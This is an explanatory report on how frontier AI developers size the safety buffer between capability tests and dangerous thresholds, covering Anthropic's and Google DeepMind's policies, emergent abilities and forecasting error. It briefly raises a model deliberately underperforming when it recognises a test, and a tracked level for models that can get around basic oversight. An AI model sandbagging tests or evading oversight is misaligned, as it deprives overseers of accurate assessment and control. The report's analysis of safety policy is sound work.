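A developer that wants to avoid a pause gains much more from preparing its safeguards in advance than from testing more often. If Anthropic had tested at every 2x, the buffer for twelve months of building would have fallen only from 190x to 94x, because most of it covers progress during the year of building. Shortening the build time by six months instead would have reduced the buffer to 32x.

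Anthropic's 6x buffer thus allowed time to detect the danger, and the company relied on a pause for time to build the safeguards. The instructions in its 2023 policy fit this reading. If a test set off the trigger and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them before it continued training. If they were not ready, it would pause, and if the alarm proved correct, it would not resume until the measures to protect the weights were in place, however much of the buffer remained. If those measures had needed another twelve months to build, the pause would have lasted about that long.

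Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause. It would use the pause to finish its security measures, while customers kept access to the models they already had. The 6x buffer was not meant to provide enough time to build the safeguards.

The company hoped never to need the pause. Joseph said there would be some time to adjust after an alert, but it might not be long, so the precautions should be ready to turn on beforehand. The build time in the formula covers only the work that remains when the trigger fires, and early preparation can reduce it to almost nothing. In the worst case, a month of tests at the average rate leaves 12 of the 42 days to finish the safeguards if training is to continue without a break.

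Joseph said that someone on one of Anthropic's safety teams asked him about once a week when the company would reach ASL-3, because the teams had to be ready when models reached a certain capability, not by a fixed date. A team in this position has to turn capability forecasts into a schedule, and if progress speeds up, its deadline moves closer without anyone deciding to change it.

### Google DeepMind's buffer

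Google DeepMind (2024) chose a longer interval and left less room for the tests. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024 and since replaced, it aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It roughly estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

Google DeepMind's buffer was the same size as the interval between its tests. It planned to design its early warning tests so that it was confident a model would trigger them before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a capability threshold. A test should therefore trigger whenever a model might become dangerous before the next round of tests.

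In the worst case, this leaves no time for the tests. If the alert threshold is again at 100, a model at 99 does not trigger it, and the next test is due at 594, almost exactly where the model becomes dangerous. If training continued at 35x a year during a month of tests, the model would be about a third past the dangerous level when they ended. To avoid this with a 6x interval, Google DeepMind would have had to use a buffer of about 8x or stop training during the tests.

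Google DeepMind's wording provides some protection. To be confident that a model will pass a test in time, test designers have to set the pass mark below their best guess. This adds a margin, but the company did not say how large it was. If a model passed the tests before the safeguards were ready, the company would also pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Its buffer, like Anthropic's, was therefore too small to cover the time needed to build safeguards.

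### Measuring the buffer in compute or in months

Google DeepMind stated part of its buffer in months because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without another large training run. Anthropic tested every three months for the same reason. In 2024 Anthropic said it measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely.

A developer can compare a buffer in months directly with its build time, but a buffer in months depends on a forecast. If overall progress is 35x a year, three months of progress is 2.4x. At 1,000x a year it is 5.6x, and the developer would have to make its tests trigger much earlier to keep the same three months. A developer that did not notice the speedup would still believe it had three months when it had about six weeks.

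Developers who measure the buffer in effective compute can tell when the next test is due without forecasting the speed of progress. If progress doubles in speed, the tests come twice as often. Shah and colleagues likewise prepare for the capabilities that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful ones for later.

As progress accelerates, a fixed amount of effective compute covers less and less time, but new buildings and chips take as long as before. A developer therefore has to use effective compute to decide when to test and months to decide when to start building.

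### Why Anthropic moved from three months to six

In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the calendar interval to six months and kept the 4x interval. Under the new policy, it would first make a quick preliminary assessment. It would run the full tests only if automated tests in the relevant fields showed a 4x gain in effective compute, or if a model had accumulated six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods. The official in charge of the policy could also order them at any time.

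Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough tests and better methods. This is a serious argument, because a hurried test that underestimates a model can use up more of the buffer than a few extra months between good tests. According to Joseph, testing mainly took up staff time, with whole teams working on the tests and some of the company's best researchers trying to bring out what a model could do.

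The change from three months to six nevertheless called for a larger buffer. At the average rate of 35x a year, effective compute grows by 2.4x in three months and by 5.9x in six. The 4x rule would usually not have triggered tests any sooner, because Anthropic now measured effective compute on models before fine-tuning. At 12x a year, that measure takes 6.7 months to grow fourfold, so the six-month rule would come first. Effective compute from all three sources of progress could therefore grow nearly sixfold between two full rounds of tests. That is almost all of the old 6x buffer, which Anthropic dropped in the same revision because it thought the science was too immature to set a precise figure.

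Anthropic added a partial remedy for the worst case. If full tests showed a model was only just below a capability threshold, the responsible official could limit further training to less than 4x until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Under such a limit, the model at 99 in the earlier example would get its next test well before 396. But the official did not have to impose the limit, and it would help only if the tests were accurate enough to show that the model was close to the threshold. Testers also had to forecast informally how much further training and better methods would raise scores before the next round of tests.

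A critic in the discussion *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that Anthropic had promised to check "routinely" whether a model was due for full tests, but had not said how often. If the checks were infrequent, more than six months could pass between full rounds. The critic considered the new rule weaker than the old one and wanted Anthropic to promise full tests at least every six months. The objection to the wording is sound, because a formula for the buffer needs a maximum interval and "routinely" does not provide one.

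Anthropic has since replaced the 2024 text too, adopting version 3.0 in February 2026. An essay by a staff member, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accompanied the release.

### Whether anyone justified the figure of 4x

Neither the 2023 policy nor the 2024 revision gives a reason for choosing 4x over 2x or 10x. Anthropic explained only why the buffer had to be larger than the interval. Google DeepMind gave no reason for its 6x interval either. Soon after the first policy appeared, a reader of Hubinger's post asked why Anthropic had picked 4x. The reader accepted that good tests take a lot of effort, but worried about how much could be missed between tests once models became very large. For example, the reader would have wanted to know what a model with three times the training compute of GPT-4 could do.

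The time that testing takes is a plausible explanation for the 4x interval. At 35x a year, a 4x interval requires a round of tests about every 142 days. If each round takes a month, the testers have almost four months between rounds to improve their methods. A 2x interval would require a round every 71 days, and they would spend more than 40 percent of their time running tests. Anthropic later complained about the three-month schedule, which suggests that even a round every 90 days was too frequent for its teams in 2024.

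In 2023 the company wrote that higher safety levels might require tests more often than every 4x, such as every 2x, or a larger buffer to allow for improvements made after training. With the buffer still at 6x, a 2x interval would have left a factor of 3 in the worst case. At the average rate, that would have given the developer about 16 weeks to run its tests instead of six.

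## How uneven progress uses up the buffer

A developer can lose its buffer even if it runs every test on time. The dangerous ability may improve much faster than general progress, the model may improve after its test, or the test may underestimate the model's abilities. At the average rate of progress, Anthropic's 2023 buffer left a factor of only about 1.1 to cover these possibilities.

### Sharp rises in a single ability

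Anthropic researchers described this problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a year before the company published its policy. The paper showed that a language model's overall error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers make the model larger and train it with more data and computing power, but its score on a single task can stay near zero and then rise sharply. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80 percent.

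Ganguli and his colleagues compared a model's overall error to a seasonal average and its performance on a single task to one day's weather. One task is such a small part of what a model does that performance on it can change quickly while the overall error hardly moves.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is performance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which took up to about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers thought their model's design might be the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM then beat chance with the same basic design and 2.5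 × 10²⁴ training operations.

That is only about five times the computation used for the earlier models that failed, less than the sixfold buffer that Anthropic chose a year later. The comparison is loose, because it mixes models from different companies and counts actual computation, not effective compute. But it shows that models can go from failing a test to passing it within one buffer, and that experts can misjudge why a model failed.

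#### The argument that scoring creates the jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had produced many of these jumps by the way they scored answers. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly as the model grows, and a scorer accepts an answer only if every token is correct. If the tokens are independent, then:

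score = (chance of getting one token right)^(number of tokens)

When all 20 tokens of an answer must be correct, steady improvement in accuracy per token looks like a sudden jump in the score. As accuracy per token rises from 90 to 95 to 99 percent, the score rises from 12 to 36 to 82 percent.

Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curves became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They claimed only that some reported cases came from the analysis, and did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

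Strict scoring often suits a commitment about dangerous capabilities. The weapons threshold in Karnofsky's example depends on a novice finishing the work, and instructions with one fatal mistake may produce nothing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) makes a similar point about arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000.

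So the danger can still arrive suddenly, even if Schaeffer and his colleagues are entirely right about the cause. Their work suggests that a developer might see it coming by measuring the steps of a task as well as the outcome. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, larger models gave the right answer a steadily higher probability even while their scores stayed close to chance, but said this did not let them predict the size at which the scores would rise.

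#### Setting a trigger for an all-or-nothing task

The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used also shows how low an alert threshold may have to be. They assume that a model's loss (its average error per token) falls as a power of its size. If the loss falls as a power *a* of compute, then for a sixfold buffer:

score at the alert threshold = (score at the dangerous level)^(6^a)

To halve the loss, a developer needs four times as much compute if *a* is 0.5, or twice as much if *a* is 1. The table assumes that a model becomes dangerous when it completes a task half the time. The last column applies Anthropic's 2023 rule of one success in ten attempts.

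| Value of *a* | Score with one-sixth of the compute | Chance of passing under the ten-attempt rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 34% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 87% |
| 0.93 | 2.5% | 22% |

The value in the last row fits GPT-3's scores of 8 and 80 percent on three-digit addition. OpenAI trained every version of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training compute rises in proportion to model size. The same value gives about 0.5 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, consistent with the measured score of less than 1 percent. But the fit is rough and covers only one task, and nobody knows the value for a weapons task.

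If a dangerous ability behaved like GPT-3's addition, a model at the edge of the buffer would usually fail all ten attempts. The testers would need about 120 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. They could instead use easier tasks, like those in Anthropic's autonomy tests, which need fewer attempts because a model at the alert threshold can pass them often enough for the testers to notice.

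Testers can also count completed steps, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does in a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports both how many of the attack's 32 steps each model completes on average and how often it finishes all of them. If a model completes 25 steps, its developer has a warning even though the model didn't finish the attack.

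#### Evidence since 2023

Later experiments have produced jumps in performance that partial credit does not remove. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues (2024), who trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored them on the probability they gave the correct answer. Scores still improved suddenly once a model's training loss fell below a certain level, whatever the model's size, which suggests that a developer could watch the loss for a warning.

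Sun and Wang (2025), also in the review by Berti and colleagues, found the opposite when they compared thousands of publicly available models on twelve benchmarks. The curves were gradual and sometimes wavy, with no sharp transition on any benchmark. But an average over thousands of models from many sources can be smooth even if an ability jumps within a single company's series of models, and a company's buffer depends on its own series.

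A third explanation allows both findings to be correct. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many small models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle longer problems than it had trained on and one that mostly could not. According to Berti and colleagues, there were 200 to 250 models at each size, and the share in the successful group rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on luck.

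A company usually trains only one model at its largest size. If this pattern holds for frontier models, which nobody has shown, a model might fail a test only because its training run happened to be one of the unsuccessful ones. The next run might succeed with hardly any more compute.

Developers who measure the buffer in effective compute can also be misled if they infer effective compute from how well a model predicts text. According to Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues (2025) found two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do. Under Anthropic's method, those models would have the same effective compute, though one might be much closer to a dangerous capability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) likewise contrasts the well-established scaling laws for overall loss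 with the inconclusive research on specific abilities.

### Improvements made after the test

People can find better ways to use a model without changing its weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such improvements in the same unit as the buffer. For each technique, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same rise in score without it.

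They searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases in which a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. In one case, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best one. This combination beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26.

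Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The table gives some examples.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual and maths questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
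| Letting a second model choose among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Running it as an agent that searches through possible actions and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |

One such technique can use up most or all of a sixfold buffer. In the earlier example, where the danger began at 600, a technique with a gain of 5 raises the model from 99 to 495 without further training. A gain of 20 raises it to 1,980, more than three times the dangerous level.

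These figures probably exaggerate the typical effect, because researchers tend to publish results on the tests where their technique does best. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning is too high because the large model in the comparison was trained on too little data for its size, and other models gave much lower estimates. A figure can also be high because more training barely helps on a particular test. One calculation came to 1.2 million, for a model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and whose final answer was chosen by majority vote among its attempts. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible and trusted the overall pattern more than any single number.

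Anthropic's informal estimate for such improvements was much lower, a factor of 3 a year, but it covered general progress, while Davidson and colleagues measured each technique separately, in fields that suited it. The narrow gain may matter more for a buffer, because an attacker needs the model to be good at only one thing. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers connected GPT-4 to the web and to laboratory robots. Given a short instruction, the system could look up how to make a chemical, write the code for the equipment and carry out the synthesis.

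These improvements are also cheap. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent, so many more people can afford it than can afford to train a frontier model. Several techniques can work together, though Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns and had too little data to check. Larger models often benefited more, so a gain measured on today's model may understate the gain on the next one.

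Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended a safety buffer, which a developer could create by lowering the success rate that counts as a pass. They thought a developer could use a smaller buffer if it watched how customers used the model and blocked risky modifications. That is reasonable for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, but a developer cannot monitor a stolen copy.

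#### More computing and newer versions

Since 2023, giving models more computing power while they work on a task has become a major source of improvement. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard measurements. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks, and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so a developer that keeps the same limit from one round of tests to the next will underestimate its newest model the most. Anyone with enough money can later run that model with more tokens.

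A company may also keep training a model after outsiders have tested it. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the model was the first to complete the 32-step simulated attack. AISI then received a newer version, which completed that attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

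The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them, so these results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company. But a test result can become outdated even when no new model is released. If a developer had set its alert threshold at a first success on Cooling Tower, AISI's first round of tests would not have triggered the alert, but a later version of the same model would have.

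### Tests that understate a model

Sometimes a better method already exists but the testers haven't used it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It solved about 33 percent. The best public system using the same model solved 62.2 percent, with more elaborate tools, more computing power and prompts written for that benchmark. If a developer had set a trigger at 50 percent, only the second result would have reached it.

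AISI keeps its token limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its usual measure. But the low limit makes the test poorly suited to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, which depends on the most the model can do. A developer therefore needs one test to follow the trend and another, with a higher token limit, to decide whether a model has triggered the commitment.

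Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI's standard set contains only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. These scores establish a minimum for what the models can do but give almost no information about how much more they could do.

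METR has the same difficulty with its software tasks. In May 2026, it estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, at 16 hours or more. It warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A company that had set the dangerous level at, say, 40 hours could not tell from this result whether it had any buffer left. Writing harder tasks could take months, as Painter warned.

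At the other extreme, a test can be too small to detect rare behaviour. Suppose one query in a million makes a model give dangerous help. A developer that tries 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding out, but a billion queries from users would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolating how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping users make dangerous chemicals.

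A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do badly on it, and then even skilled elicitation could miss the ability.

### The pace of progress in 2025 and 2026

Broad measures of capability rose steadily in this period. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the index's trend over the previous two years at 14 points a year. Its scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-5 from August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, imply about 16 points a year. At these rates, the index rises by seven or eight points in six months.

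Over six months of 2026, AI models went from solving almost none of the ARC-AGI-3 test to solving most of it. The test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive environments that humans can solve completely. When the foundation released the test in March, the best AI model scored 0.50 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just rated Critical for cyber risk, scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

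ARC-AGI-3 does not test a dangerous ability, and the March and September scores come from different companies' models. But a developer who followed only the index would have seen ordinary progress over those six months. Ganguli and colleagues described this contrast in 2022. Here it appears in frontier models, over a period no longer than the one Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed between full rounds of tests.

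AISI's measurements of cyber ability show the pace of progress changing. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its standard tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than expected from either trend.

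METR's figures for software tasks are similar. AISI calculated from them that the length of tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. For tasks that models complete half the time, METR's January 2026 estimate was a doubling every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR issued a correction that lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

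To see how these rates affect a buffer, suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 16-hour tasks, and the alert threshold is four hours. The horizon has to double twice to cross this buffer. The last column assumes the worst case, in which a model scores just below the alert threshold and the next test comes six months later.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Time to cross the buffer | Time left after six months |
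|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7x | 16 months | 10 months |
| 4.7 months | 2.4x | 9.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 4 months | 2.8x | 8 months | 2 months |
| 89 days | About 4x | 5.9 months | None |

At an 89-day doubling time, the model reaches the dangerous level a few days before the next test. At a four-month doubling time, the developer has two months to run its tests and finish its safeguards. A company that planned on the eight-month estimate in November 2025 would have expected 16 months between the alert and the dangerous level. Three months later, the revised estimate would have cut that to less than ten months, even though the company's tests and thresholds had not changed.

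The calculation simplifies by treating the time horizon as the capability that matters. AISI cautions that models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly, yet easily complete others that humans find hard. It timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the others, and its results for long tasks are based on very few examples. A developer can still use the doubling time to check how much of its lead time a fixed interval between tests would take up.

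### How well researchers can forecast the next model

A reliable forecast would let a developer start building safeguards before any test raised an alarm. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores, using 38 released models. They fitted each method to the older models and checked its predictions for the newer ones. The typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting the score of the best model at a given time ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points.

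The most accurate method, with a typical error of 8.2 points, first predicted a general ability score from the release date and then predicted the benchmark result from that score. Pimpale and colleagues forecast new models with a similar but less accurate method, which had an error of 9.5 points. They chose it because it needed only release dates and public ratings from users who compare models' answers. Predictions based on training compute alone missed by 11.9 points, and those that combined compute with the user ratings missed by 19.7.

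An error of 9.5 points is large for a score that triggers a commitment. If a company has committed to stop at 50 percent and the forecast for its next model is 41 percent, an ordinary forecasting error is enough to push the model's score past the threshold. The errors come from general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Pimpale and colleagues had no comparable record of errors for tests of dangerous abilities, and they warned that the small number of leading models made their error estimates noisy.

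A February 2025 paper forecast scores for January 2026 on three harder benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software skills, it predicted 54 percent with simple tools and 87 percent with the best public methods. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, it predicted 55 and 66 percent. The 33-point gap on the software test is more than three times the forecasting method's typical error, so how hard people try to get the most out of a model affected the prediction more than the usual uncertainty about the model itself.

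Pimpale and colleagues thought the gap was narrower on Cybench because far fewer people had tried to improve results on that test. If so, cyber ability had more room for improvement after training than the published scores suggested, which makes the narrower gap less reassuring. Their method also left out the gains from letting models use more computing while they work, so they thought their forecasts might be too conservative.

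A trend can look stable and still fail to predict the next models. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, though it did not present this as a prediction. When it left out any single model, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the next two models far exceeded the trend. In May 2026, AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. How early a developer has to set its trigger depends on which it was.

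## Acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its sixfold buffer with a burden of proof, known as the cannot-rule-out standard. Under the 2023 policy, a model kept its ordinary safeguards until its test results set off the trigger. Under the new policy, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below each capability threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it.

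The two rules differ most when a test is uninformative. Suppose a model scores badly and the testers cannot tell whether the model is weak or the test is poor. The 2023 rule let training continue on the basis of the low score, whereas under the cannot-rule-out standard the developer must strengthen its safeguards because it has not ruled out the dangerous capability. The stricter standard does not help if the developer wrongly trusts a bad test, because it will then think it has ruled the capability out.

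Anthropic doubted that the science of testing could support a precise buffer. It also argued that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

### What Anthropic had to show

Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold unless there was a surprising advance in methods for improving models after training. It counted only methods available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large custom infrastructure. The margin also had to cover customers who fine-tuned the model through Anthropic's products, and thieves who improved a stolen copy in the months after the test. Anthropic conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

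For weapons, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic compared what such people could do using the model with what they could do using the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

The case had four parts: threat models, tests, elicitation and forecasts.

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it, and which missing abilities in the AI model currently prevent it. Anthropic had to argue convincingly that its threat models covered the most likely and most damaging possibilities and left out none that carried substantial risk. A fixed set of tests cannot provide that assurance, because a model can score below every threshold and still be dangerous in a way that nobody tested.

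The tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to explain the results and check that a low score came from the model's limits rather than a fault in the test. They also had to consider any findings from outside testers.

For elicitation, Anthropic had to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with a realistic attacker's resources. Because an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model, the researchers tested versions without refusal training. At a minimum, they fine-tuned these versions to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. In 2023 the company had instead set the amount of compute for elicitation at 1 percent of the training compute. Matching an attacker's resources makes more sense, because those resources do not depend on how much compute the developer used for training. But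 an auditor can check a share of compute more easily than a judgement about what attackers can do.

Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how far a model's scores might rise before the next full round of evaluations. These forecasts were the least developed part of the case, and Anthropic hoped to make them reliable enough to use in decisions about risk.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of the policy, judged the case from a written report. If they decided to release the model, they had to share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. The policy did not require either body to approve the release.

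If the case failed, Anthropic would apply its ASL-3 safeguards and test whether the model also needed ASL-4. The company expected that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even though no model was demonstrably close to a threshold.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training when a model passed narrowly, but only a tight limit would help. If a model is at 500 on the scale of effective compute and the danger begins at 600, a 1.2x increase would make it dangerous, and the usual fourfold increase would take it to 2,000.

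Anthropic kept the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as an early warning for its automated AI research threshold. It considered a model without this ability safely below the threshold. If a model had the ability, Anthropic would test for the threshold itself and aim to have its ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready. In 2023, a similar level of autonomy had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but Anthropic had since decided that this level did not require ASL-3.

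### How large a buffer "unlikely" implies

A developer that says a model is unlikely to become dangerous before the next test is relying on a buffer, even if it does not state one. The illustrative calculation below shows how large that buffer has to be. It does not come from any company's policy.

Suppose testers estimate how much more effective compute a model needs to become dangerous, and the true figure is within a factor of *s* of their estimate about two-thirds of the time. If their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of overshoot before the next test is at most 5 percent when:

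estimated distance ≥ interval × s^1.645

For a 30 percent chance, the exponent is 0.524. The table uses Anthropic's interval of 4x and ignores the time that the tests take.

| Accuracy of the estimate (*s*) | Distance needed for a 5% chance | Distance needed for a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 7.8x | 4.9x |
| Within a factor of 2 | 12.5x | 5.8x |
| Within a factor of 3 | 24x | 7.1x |
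| Within a factor of 5 | 56x | 9.3x |

Anthropic did not say what probability it meant by "unlikely." With estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, a developer needs a distance of 24x if "unlikely" means 5 percent and 7.1x if it means 30 percent.

Anthropic's old 6x buffer left a factor of about 1.1 for error after a month of tests. To keep the worst-case chance of overshoot at 5 percent, the testers would have had to estimate the distance to the dangerous capability to within 6 or 7 percent two-thirds of the time. Davidson and colleagues found single techniques worth a fivefold increase in training compute or more, so the real errors are probably far larger. Anthropic was right that it could not defend the 6x figure, but large errors call for a larger buffer, which the new policy did not guarantee.

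### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind kept separate alert thresholds but stopped publishing a figure for how far they are below its critical capability levels. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on a model family, describes the thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels. The company sets them so that if a model does not reach the alert threshold, models are unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular tests. The calculation above applies here too, because "unlikely" again has no number.

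In version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind describes the alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. The thresholds serve the same purpose as before, so the company may have changed only its wording, or it may have cut the buffer sharply. Readers cannot tell which from the old and new descriptions.

It is also unclear how much time the buffer has to cover. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute. Under version 3.1, it fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It assesses a later version only if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

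An alert at Google DeepMind has milder consequences than a failed case at Anthropic. Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on applying safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold instead. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a similar correction only if more than 6x remained, whereas Google DeepMind does not say how far away the model must be.

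An alert may not give Google DeepMind much of a head start on its safeguards either, because the company may choose specific measures only when a model reaches a critical level. It cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate. However, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company applies some safeguards earlier as part of ordinary development, which reduces the work left to do.

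#### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover risks of "significant" harm, below the "severe" harm that defines a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes them from alert thresholds, which signal that a model may be approaching a critical level. A tracked level is itself a capability threshold, with its own risk assessment and safeguards.

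One tracked level concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is like the critical level for the same risk, but the harm is significant instead of severe. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness. By definition, a model reaches this level when it knows enough about its own circumstances, and is good enough at getting around basic oversight, that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

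Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk, including from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

The GovAI reviewer welcomed the tracked levels because they make the company manage some risks before they become severe. A developer that has already built safeguards for a lower level has less to build when a model reaches the higher one. But the reviewer pointed out that the framework does not explain the difference between significant and severe harm, or which tests would show that a model has reached the stealth level. Without that information, nobody can estimate how much notice a tracked level gives. Google DeepMind also defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels, so there is no stated buffer below the tracked ones.

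### The European Code of Practice

EU rules require a safety margin but let the developer decide its size. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet the Code's criteria for managing risk, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains.

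Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, developers must include an "appropriate" safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability improvements after the assessment, tests that understate a model's abilities, and people getting around safeguards. Developers also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They can choose how much error to allow for.

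### Models that developers could not clear

By May 2025, Anthropic had two capability thresholds for weapons. The lower one, for helping people with basic technical training, required ASL-3 safeguards. The company expected the higher one, for substantially helping a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, to require ASL-4. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold, but this was the first model for which it could not clearly rule that out. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4. The ASL-3 measures, which had taken about 20 months to prepare, were ready when the company released the model.

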